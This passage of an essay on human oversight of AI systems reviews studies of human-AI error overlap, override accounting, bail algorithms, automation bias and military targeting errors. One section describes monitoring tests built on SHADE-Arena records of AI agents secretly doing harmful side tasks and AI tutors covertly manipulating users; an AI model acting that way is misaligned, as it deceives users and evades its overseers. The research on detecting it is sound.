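People answered about half of all questions correctly but only 29% of those the AI got wrong, so their overall accuracy was a poor guide to how often they could correct the AI. The error consistency works out to about 0.26. Part of this overlap reflects differences between the tests, since both people and the AI did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, which is very hard. The AI scored 19% on it and people scored 12.5%.

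Someone who always knew whether to choose the AI's answer or the human's could have reached about 78%. The researchers tried to get close to this by using the AI's answer when it was confident and the human's when it wasn't. Their best rule reached 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. The study was far too small to reliably detect a gain of that size, so it can't show whether the rule helped.

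The rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions, partly because its confidence was a poor sign of where people would do better. On the deception tests, the AI was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The Air Force's target recogniser had the same problem.

People and AI had more potential to do better together than either alone, which is called complementarity, on questions where the AI was least confident. On 122 such questions, the AI scored 37.7% and the human majority 35.2%, but choosing whichever was right each time would have scored 53.3%. The best practical rule reached 41.8%. In majority votes, this gain was too small to rule out chance.

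### Different errors and different habits

The kinds of case that people and AI each get wrong may be more useful than confidence for deciding which to trust. In one test, people and GPT-5-mini judged conversations in which an AI tutor might be secretly trying to make a user do something unsafe. The cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as steering someone towards giving out a researcher's email address, while those that only GPT-5-mini caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. The researchers found this pattern by reading a small number of errors after the test, so it still needs to be tested. If it holds in new cases, an organisation could send suspected manipulation to a person and suspicious links to the AI.

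Another test, SHADE-Arena, used records of AI agents that had sometimes carried out a harmful task alongside their assigned one. People and GPT-5-mini gave different verdicts on 60% of these records, compared with about 51% expected if their errors were independent, given their accuracy. Both did poorly, so this disagreement may be less of an opportunity for them to complement each other than it seems. People were right on 42% of the records and the AI on 58%, while calling every record suspicious would have been right on about 67%.

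If one judge tends to answer "suspicious" and another "not suspicious", they will make different errors even if neither has understood the record. So a low error correlation makes it possible for judges to complement each other, but an organisation also needs a way to tell whose answer to use.

Xu and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's answers made their errors more like the AI's. On the questions where the AI was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be chance. Error consistency therefore rose from about 0.25 to 0.36. People adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong.

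The participants were crowd workers, which limits how far the results apply to professionals. They scored 44% on graduate-level science questions that a physicist or chemist in the right field would answer much better. They could also use the internet and other AI tools, which may have made their errors more like GPT-5-mini's. The researchers chose tests partly because of evidence that AI did much better on them than ordinary people. They didn't choose questions for being unfamiliar to the AI, and some may have been in its training data. The 8.9% therefore measures how often lay people can correct a strong model on fairly standard questions. A trained analyst might do much better with images from a new sensor.

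### Forecasts when the AI's quality is unknown

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) explains mathematically why shared errors matter so much in unfamiliar conditions. It considers a forecaster who receives an AI system's prediction but doesn't know how accurate the system is on that kind of question. If she knew exactly how her errors and the AI's were related to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in its prediction. Without that knowledge, she needs a way to use the prediction that will help her however accurate it is.

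Let $\theta$ be the true value and $\phi_H$ her own judgment, scaled so that it is the best forecast she can make alone. In their basic model, she can guarantee an improvement by giving the AI's forecast some positive weight if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta \, \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the highest between her errors and the AI's. The fraction is the share of the variation in her judgments that is error. If the errors are unrelated or negatively related, $\gamma$ is zero or less, and she only needs to believe that the AI's forecast is positively related to the truth.

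The condition is harder to meet when the person's and the AI's errors are positively related, especially for a good forecaster. If $\delta$ is 0.4 and half the variation in a forecaster's judgments is error, she can benefit as long as $\gamma$ is below 0.2. If only a tenth is error, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.04. When errors overlap a lot, the AI is sure to help only people whose own judgment is poor, and they might do better to let the AI decide.

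Byun and Wilder then compared human and language-model forecasts in two collections. The first, ForecastBench, contains questions about future events. The errors of human experts and GPT-5 on these questions had a correlation of 0.963, which would mean that the two were wrong in almost exactly the same way. The second collection consists of 43 social science experiments, where people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each effect. Their errors had a correlation of 0.216.

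The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how much the forecasters had in common. On a yes-or-no question, an unexpected "yes" makes every forecast too low. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and two people's forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the answer and to each other. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86. The human experts' average squared error was also 0.514, whereas answering 50% every time would give 0.25. An error that large suggests a problem with the data or with how the researchers processed them. The modest overlap found in the social science experiments is easier to believe.

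The researchers also tried to make the models err differently, for instance by telling them to forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Across 12 combinations of instructions and collections, the correlation became negative only once, falling from 0.216 to −0.338 for the social science experiments. Combining the forecasts then reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. The instruction had made the model's own forecasts less accurate but slightly more useful in combination with human forecasts.

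An organisation that measures the relation between human and AI errors on some topics cannot always rely on it for others. Byun and Wilder worked out how best to weight human and AI forecasts on some topics, then applied those weights to a topic they had left out. They compared the result with weights calculated from that topic itself. The weights from the other topics did just as well on experiments about agenda setting in the news, but produced about six times the squared error on experiments about attitudes to immigration. On ForecastBench questions about prices, they did better than the topic's own weights, perhaps because they were calculated from more data.

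Some of these differences must be noise, because the 43 experiments are spread over ten topics. But they still give reason to doubt that a person who complements an AI system on familiar topics will complement it as well on a new one. An organisation needs known correct answers from the new topic to check this, and these may be scarce.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful result. In its method, a person lists the answers she thinks possible, and an AI system removes unlikely ones and adds ones she may have missed. The researchers report that the combined lists could contain the correct answer more often, or be shorter, than lists from either alone. This is an easier goal than picking the right answer, because someone still has to choose from the list. One version of the method can adapt to distribution shift, but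 it needs the true answer after every case. A doctor who gets a laboratory result the next day could use it more easily than an officer who never learns who was in a vehicle.

### A human lead that shrank in six months

Even a careful comparison can soon become outdated. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. Players get no instructions and have to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The games are meant to require very little prior knowledge, so that experience with other tasks is less of an advantage.

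People could solve every game when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, while the best AI systems scored less than 1%. The foundation's verified scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | AI system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of games it solved. By this measure, people lost most of a nearly total lead in under six months.

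On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, manages its record of earlier moves and passes on its actions. The 62.7% score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation treats that score as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9% score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it at each step. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that the gap between the two scores isn't progress over time.

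To judge how fast models are improving, we should use the standard harness throughout. To decide whether a person would do better than a particular AI product, we should test it with the harness its users will have, just as we would let the person take notes if she could do so at work. If the 99.9% score is confirmed, people have almost no advantage over that version of the system on these games.

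The human lead may have shrunk partly because this kind of task became more familiar to AI. Developers had months to study the format and prepare models for it, although they didn't have the games used for verified scores. The same can happen in practice, as when Maven's engineers retrained its detectors on images from new terrain. A case that only a person can handle may become routine for the AI within months, while a different change leaves the AI worse than the person at another task.

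ARC-AGI-3 is also a favourable setting for learning something new. The rules of each game stay fixed, the player sees the result of every action immediately, and a mistake only wastes moves. An AI system that learns quickly under those conditions may still do badly when an opponent changes the rules and nobody reports which decisions were wrong. People find that situation hard too, so we can't tell from the scores whether people or AI would do better in it.

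## Whether human overrides improve results when conditions change

A person overrides an AI system by replacing its answer or action with another. The two may make different errors, but this only helps if the person overrides the AI's wrong answers and leaves its right ones alone. Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas, also asked when a clinician should correct a formula.

### The broken leg

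In his 1954 book, Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a probability of 90%, but then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick with the equation, even though it remains as accurate for professors in general. It doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have estimated their effect from the data.

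Broken-leg cues take their name from this story. In 1957, Meehl warned clinicians not to take too much comfort from the example, because few of the special facts they notice about a patient are as reliable as a broken leg. Anyone can confirm that a leg is broken, a broken leg almost always keeps people at home, and understanding why doesn't require a disputed theory of personality.

We can work out how strong a cue needs to be. Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is right with probability $a$. Let $LR$ be how many times more common the cue is among the system's errors than among its correct answers. Switching to the other answer makes an error less likely if

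$$LR > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is 1 for a system that is right half the time, 9 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 49 for one that is right 98% of the time. A cue with a ratio of 22, about as strong as the Flemish doctors' gut feelings were for serious infection, would justify overriding the second system but not the third, which would still be right about 69% of the time when the cue was present. So a hunch that people should ignore in ordinary conditions may be worth following when changed conditions make the system less reliable.

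Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, and their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. This is understandable, because every case has something unusual about it. A judge may notice that a defendant has an out-of-state address and easily imagine him running away. To know whether the address justifies an override, she would have to know how often it accompanies the formula's errors and how often it accompanies its correct predictions, and nobody keeps count of this in their head.

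Her feedback is also lopsided. She may hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but she won't find out if someone she detains would have caused no trouble.

### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

The value of a person's overrides is the number of errors she corrects minus the number of correct answers she spoils. If the AI is right with probability $a$ on each of $n$ cases, and the person corrects a share $c$ of its errors and spoils a share $s$ of its correct answers, then

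$$\text{net gain} = n\,[(1-a)\,c - a\,s]$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are familiar to the AI and 100 are not. The AI is right on 98% of the familiar cases and half of the unfamiliar ones. On familiar cases, the human overseer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers. On unfamiliar cases, a skilled overseer corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 20% of the correct answers, while a less skilled one corrects 25% and wrongly overrides 40%.

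| Cases | AI right | AI wrong | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar | 882 | 18 | 9 | 26.5 | −17.5 |
| 100 unfamiliar, skilled overseer | 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| 100 unfamiliar, less skilled overseer | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 20 | −7.5 |

The AI alone gets 932 cases right. With the skilled overseer the total rises to about 934.5, and with the less skilled one it falls to 907. The two overseers do equally well on nine-tenths of the cases, so their performance on the unfamiliar tenth determines whether oversight helps.

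The skilled overseer's gain is tiny because she loses nearly as much on familiar cases as she gains on unfamiliar ones. If fewer than about 9% of cases were unfamiliar, her overrides would make results worse overall. If she left the familiar cases alone, the total would be 952. Knowing which cases are unfamiliar helps far more here than getting slightly better at correcting the AI.

The formula also implies that overrides help if $c/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. This is the same threshold as for a broken-leg cue, because an override is a kind of cue that the AI is wrong. On familiar cases, the overseer's ratio is about 17, below the 49 she would need. On unfamiliar cases, the threshold is only 1, and the skilled overseer's ratio is 3. The less skilled overseer's ratio is below 1, which means she is more likely to override the AI when it is right than when it is wrong.

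This accounting weights all errors equally. An overseer who spoils many answers may still be worth having if her interventions do little harm and prevent terrible errors, as when a pharmacist holds a prescription overnight. When there are more than two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer corrects the error only if she replaces it with the right one.

When errors are rare and tolerable, it makes sense to do without overrides. Kahneman and Klein recommend this for personal loans, where they report that algorithms have made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. Few borrowers default, so loan officers struggle to identify those who will.

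### Overrides in companies

Companies often override computer forecasts and later find out what customers bought. A 2009 study by Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues used such records, covering more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In each company, software forecast demand for a product and planners could adjust the figure, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances.

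The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. We would expect this if planners mostly made large changes for a specific reason, such as a promotion that the software didn't know about, and small ones because a number looked slightly off. Planners also did much worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, probably because they were too optimistic about sales.

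This result is fairly favorable to human judgment, but planners chose which forecasts to adjust, and they may have chosen those where the software was easiest to beat. The study supports letting planners adjust forecasts based on what they know about an upcoming event, but not letting them adjust every forecast.

An experiment is a better way to find out what happens when people can override a tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, reports one at an automobile spare-parts retailer. The retailer used a data-driven tool to make decisions about its products, and merchants could overrule it in case they had information it lacked. Their overrides reduced profits by nearly 6% on average, but the effect depended on the product's stage. Overrides increased profits on growth-stage products and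 reduced them on mature and declining ones.

A growing product has a short sales history, so the tool has less to learn from, while a merchant may know which new cars are starting to need the part. For a mature product, years of sales data already contain most of what she knows. The result fits the idea that people add value when a case is familiar to them but not to the tool. However, a product's stage doesn't directly measure how unfamiliar it is to the tool, and demand for a declining part is changing too.

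Financial analysts show a similar pattern, although they weren't overriding an AI. In a study published in 2024, Sean Cao and colleagues compared human analysts with an AI they had built to predict share prices from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. The AI did better than most of the analysts, especially when there was a lot of public information to process, but the analysts did better when knowledge of a particular firm or industry mattered, such as for firms in financial distress or with many intangible assets. Combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI's produced better predictions than the AI alone, with fewer extreme errors.

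The researchers combined the forecasts statistically, so no analyst had to decide when to trust the AI. People with useful information can still do badly when they have to make that decision themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires.

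### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues' study gives the most detailed picture of how much overseers differ. It covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm used facts such as age and prior arrests to score each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

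It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes. A stricter judge might detain more people than the algorithm recommends even if she agrees with it about who is most dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

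The researchers also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Depending on the assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers extrapolated from the more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if the court had released everyone below each score.

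At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The good judges did better than the model of their decisions, which corresponds to a positive $C$ in the lens model, and the bad judges did worse. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while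 the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

The weaker judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the case in front of them. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, apparently because they took that crime as a sign that others might offend too. There was no detectable change in misconduct.

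A court would have trouble reserving overrides for the judges who use them well. Those judges had about as many years of experience as the others, and the main difference in their backgrounds was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. The researchers could estimate the share of judges who used overrides well but could not reliably identify them, even with hundreds of cases for the average judge.

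The law in this city doesn't allow judges to pursue aims other than preventing misconduct, which weakens the objection that they were doing so. The researchers also got similar results when they counted only violent crime, only missed court dates, or only particular groups of defendants. A more important limit for oversight is that the study mostly concerns familiar cases. The city had developed the algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times. The judges also had little chance to notice anything unusual, because they usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

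The data end in March 2020 because the pandemic stopped the in-person interviews and the city stopped using the algorithm. So the study can't show whether the judges' overrides would have become more useful in the months that followed, when a model trained on earlier defendants might have been least reliable.

### When a tool breaks

An implementation glitch at a child-maltreatment hotline provides a closer test of whether people notice a failing tool. Call workers there use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and in some cases the tool showed them the wrong score. This let Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compare workers' decisions when the score was right and when it was wrong.

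After the tool arrived, the workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. Nobody had told them which scores to distrust, so they presumably noticed when a score didn't fit what they had learned from the caller and the family's records. In the terms used above, their $c$ was higher than their $s$, though this alone doesn't show that their overrides were right often enough to help.

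The workers had two advantages. The glitch changed the score but not the families, so the cases were still familiar, and the workers had information that didn't come from the tool. An overseer has neither advantage when the world has changed and she sees only the AI's output. Independent information seems to matter in medicine too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and others, in which AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

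The COVID-19 pandemic changed the conditions in which many medical algorithms worked. Hospitals run by the University of Michigan used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 letter by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described how COVID-19 patients changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This was a concept shift, because the correct prediction for the same fever was now different. The model produced so many false alerts that the hospitals' clinical AI committee turned it off in April 2020.

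A related study by Andrew Wong and colleagues found that at 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in the weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Some of the increase may have been justified, because hospitals had postponed routine admissions and the remaining patients were sicker. Nobody tested whether patients did better after Michigan turned the model off.

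Still, when Michigan's committee overrode the model, it could see that alerts had risen everywhere at once and make one decision for all of them, which no individual doctor could do. A doctor at a bedside sees one questionable alert and has to decide whether that patient is an exception. Gaube and colleagues call the committee's approach systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs. Because it uses evidence from many cases, it avoids much of the problem of treating too many cases as exceptions, but it is too slow for the first patients affected.

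### Experiments that changed the data

Field studies rarely reveal exactly which cases were unfamiliar to the AI, but researchers can choose them in an experiment. In 2021, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin had people make predictions with the help of a machine learning model, on data that either resembled the model's training data or differed from it (a covariate shift). People relied on the model more on the unfamiliar data than on the familiar data, which was worse than the excessive trust the researchers had thought possible.

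Participants probably overrelied on the model because the unfamiliar cases were harder for them as well, which made them less confident in their own answers. Relying on the model would be reasonable if it performed better than they did, but its performance had got worse. Telling people that a model can perform differently on different kinds of data reduced their overreliance. Showing them charts of the data and of the model's performance didn't seem to help.

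In a 2022 follow-up, Chiang and Yin gave people short tutorials on machine learning. An interactive tutorial about the specific model led people who were good at the task to rely on the model less in unfamiliar cases, but made no difference to people who were bad at the task. This is roughly the desired outcome, since only the first group had something better to rely on, but it also means that a warning can't make up for a lack of skill at the task.

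Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan reached a somewhat more hopeful result in 2021. Their participants used a model's help to predict whether defendants would reoffend or to guess people's occupations from short biographies. On familiar examples, people who could override the model did worse than the model alone. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar examples, mainly because the model was less accurate on them, and people still didn't reliably do better than the model. Interactive explanations of the model's predictions made people like the model more but didn't make them much more accurate.

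Most participants in these experiments were laypeople with no relevant professional experience. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed the causes of acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one, which for instance diagnosed heart failure in obese patients whatever their X-rays showed.

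The biased model resembles one that has learned a shortcut from its training data and is then used on patients for whom the shortcut fails. If clinicians reacted the same way to a real mixture of good and bad advice, they would do better without AI once the shortcut failed for about a fifth of patients. The researchers also showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. These images often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have exposed the bias, but they didn't help enough to make up for the bad advice.

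### What a hundred experiments found

These results are consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which covered 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

Whether adding a person helped depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone, which is the most relevant result for oversight. Adding a person made results worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but when the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are better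 at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong, so they correct more wrong answers for each right answer they spoil.

A shift that drops the AI from 98% to 50% may leave the person as the better judge, and so move the pair from the group that showed losses to the group that showed gains. That would support using people as a safeguard in unfamiliar conditions, but the meta-analysis compares different tasks, each with its own AI and participants. It doesn't follow one group of people whose AI gets worse while they work with it. Someone who has learned over months that the AI is better than she is may keep deferring to it after that stops being true, as Chiang and Yin's participants did within a single session.

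The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they mostly predate today's AI systems. As systems become more capable, more familiar tasks will tend to fall into the group where people make the results worse. The experiments don't show what happens in cases where a more capable system still fails.

### Automation bias

People may also fail to use their own good judgment because automation bias leads them to check less. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this bias in 1999 with students who flew a simulated aircraft and watched a set of gauges. Some students had an automated aid that alerted them to problems and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

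When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for students who had only the gauges. Students with the aid could have done as well, since the task was easy with the gauges alone, but having the aid led them to stop looking. When the aid recommended a wrong action, 65% of the students followed the recommendation, even though the gauges contradicted it.

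Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of all levels chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%, so even the most experienced were still misled in a large share of cases.

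Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial was small, and the physicians were free to ignore the advice.

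Automation bias isn't always harmful, because it reduces the number of correct answers people overturn as well as the number of errors they fix. Suppose the skilled overseer in the invented example suppresses half her overrides at random. Her loss on familiar cases shrinks from 17.5 to about 8.7 and her gain on unfamiliar ones from 20 to 10, so her overall contribution stays slightly positive. If she suppresses half her overrides only on unfamiliar cases, because she feels less sure of herself there, her net loss is about 7.5. She would do best to defer to the AI on familiar cases and trust herself more on unfamiliar ones.

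Her employer can make that habit harder to form. An overseer who makes a mistake by following the AI can point to its recommendation, but if she overrides it, she has to answer for the result. Albright found evidence of this among bail judges in a natural experiment where they received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer because the algorithm would share the blame if a released defendant reoffended.

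A judge can think that a defendant is dangerous, know that the algorithm has missed something, and still find it safer to follow the algorithm. Better information about the algorithm's accuracy may not change this kind of deference, because it doesn't come from a mistaken belief about the algorithm. To benefit from her judgment in unfamiliar cases, the court would have to make clear in advance that it won't hold a reasonable override against her. Protecting overrides in every case would also encourage the unnecessary ones that made most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study perform worse than the algorithm. The court would therefore have to limit the protection to cases with features it can check, such as a type of offence missing from the algorithm's training data.

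## Decisions to use lethal force

An officer who oversees a targeting system gets less feedback than a bail judge. A court can find out how many released defendants reoffend, but a military often doesn't find out how many of its strikes hit the wrong people, because anyone who could report the errors is dead or lives in enemy territory. The officer also faces an opponent who is trying to mislead her.

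### Five tasks in one decision

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, US analysts followed a white Toyota Corolla through the city for about eight hours. They had intelligence that attackers would use such a car, and they saw the driver load containers they took for explosives. The US military fired a missile from a drone at the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The containers held water, and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

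The analysts did part of this work well. They found a white Corolla and kept track of it through a crowded city. They failed when they inferred what the driver intended and judged who was near the car. These tasks differ in how well they meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, valid cues and a chance to learn them:

| Task | Regularity | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
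| Detecting an object | High until the terrain or sensor changes | Plentiful | Often quick, from a second look or another sensor |
| Identifying it | Fairly high, unless someone has disguised it | Plentiful, mostly on training images | Good in training, patchy in combat |
| Inferring intent | Low, and dependent on local habits | Few real attacks | Rare, especially after a strike |
| Judging expected civilian harm | High for blast effects, low for who is present | Many estimates | Poor unless someone visits the site |
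| Deciding whether to fire | Depends on the other tasks and on values | Mostly exercises | No outcome shows that the balance was right |

Detection and identification are the photo interpreter's tasks, and instructors can test people on them using images whose contents the instructors already know. Judging intent is much harder to learn. Few officers ever watch a real attack develop, so they mostly practise on scenarios that their own side wrote. A strike that kills a driver also removes evidence of intent, because nobody sees where the driver was going.

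Estimates of civilian harm depend partly on regular effects, such as how far a bomb throws its fragments, which engineers can measure on a test range. They also depend on irregular facts that such tests can't establish, such as how many people are asleep in a particular house. The decision to fire requires a judgment as well as a prediction, because the law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Experience can improve an officer's estimates of both, but she can't learn from later events how much harm is excessive.

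### How wrong strikes come to light

After the Kabul strike, US officials pointed to a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried a bomb. Investigators later thought a gas cylinder was the more likely cause. The Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the strike, a week after The New York Times published a reconstruction of the driver's day. If no reporters had been able to work in Kabul, the analysts might have continued to count the strike as a success and learned to trust the same cues more.

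Two journalists, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, tried to measure how often this happens. For a 2017 article in The New York Times Magazine, they visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in parts of northern Iraq that the Islamic State had held. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied about one in 157. A strike can kill civilians and still hit its intended target, so these aren't rates of mistaken identity, and the areas they visited may not have been typical. But the survey's rate is about 31 times the official one, so an officer who judged her estimates of civilian harm by the official figures would have thought them far more accurate than the survey suggests.

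### Whether warfare is a regular environment

Kahneman and Klein class warfare and poker as highly valid environments because the best moves reliably increase the chance of success. This is plausible for many tactical choices. A commander who destroys an enemy's radars before sending in bombers has improved his odds, even if he loses the battle. But their reason doesn't cover the judgment that a driver is a civilian, which isn't a move that helps to win. By their own account of fractionated expertise, "warfare" is too broad a category to rate as a whole.

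The comparison with poker also has limits. A poker player can bluff but can't add cards to the deck, whereas an opponent in war can introduce a weapon that nobody has seen or stop using the radio that analysts rely on to find him. Poker players also see many of their opponents' cards at the end of a hand, so they can learn how often each opponent bluffs. Officers seldom learn as much about what the other side was doing.

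Warfare therefore seems regular enough for people to become skilled at detection, at identifying known equipment and at much of tactics. But Kahneman and Klein's claim gives little reason to trust intuitions about intent or about who is inside a building.

### What naval officers do with an unknown aircraft

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy began a research programme that included a study of how officers handle aircraft that might be hostile. George Kaempf, Gary Klein, Marvin Thordsen and Steve Wolf published the study in 1996. They interviewed commanding officers and tactical action officers, who direct a ship's weapons. The officers came from cruisers with Aegis, a computerised system for tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles. Most of the incidents they studied were real encounters with forces that might have attacked.

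*Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) reports that officers made 87% of 103 diagnoses by matching the situation's features to a familiar category. In 12%, about a dozen cases, the officer built a story to explain what he saw. One officer, for example, explained an aircraft's erratic course by supposing that it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Though rare, such stories were the key part of the decision in several incidents.

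The researchers also examined 78 decisions about what to do. Officers adopted a course of action without deliberate evaluation in 78% of them, imagined how it would go in 18%, and compared options in 4%. So these officers relied on recognition even more than the fire commanders did. But as in the fireground study, the percentages are based on officers' memories and don't show how often the officers were right. An officer who mistook an airliner for a fighter because two features fitted would also count as having matched features.

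Recognition has the advantage of speed. Klein cites a 1994 study by James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Hall, in which naval officers did worse after learning to scan every item of evidence systematically than when they could look at only what they needed. He also describes a chess experiment that cut the time per move from about 2.6 minutes to 6 seconds. Blunders rose from 11% to 25% of moves among moderately strong players but stayed at 7–8% among experts. This suggests that time pressure alone may not ruin an expert's judgment if she knows the patterns. Neither study tested people on situations for which they had no pattern.

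### USS Vincennes: a false match

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew had heard that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there. One crew member picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at the airfield, and others began to call the airliner an F-14. The airliner didn't answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain shot it down.

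The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's own recordings contradicted the crew's identification of the aircraft as an F-14. The airliner was climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards them. When someone suggested it might be a commercial flight, the captain acknowledged the remark, but the crew kept treating the aircraft as an F-14. The inquiry concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

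Later analysts proposed a less psychological explanation for the reports that the airliner was descending. The tracking system had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have got the American aircraft's data. Both explanations may be partly right, but they call for different remedies, since training people to doubt their first impression wouldn't correct a confusing display.

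*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the system had accurate data on the aircraft's altitude and civilian code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

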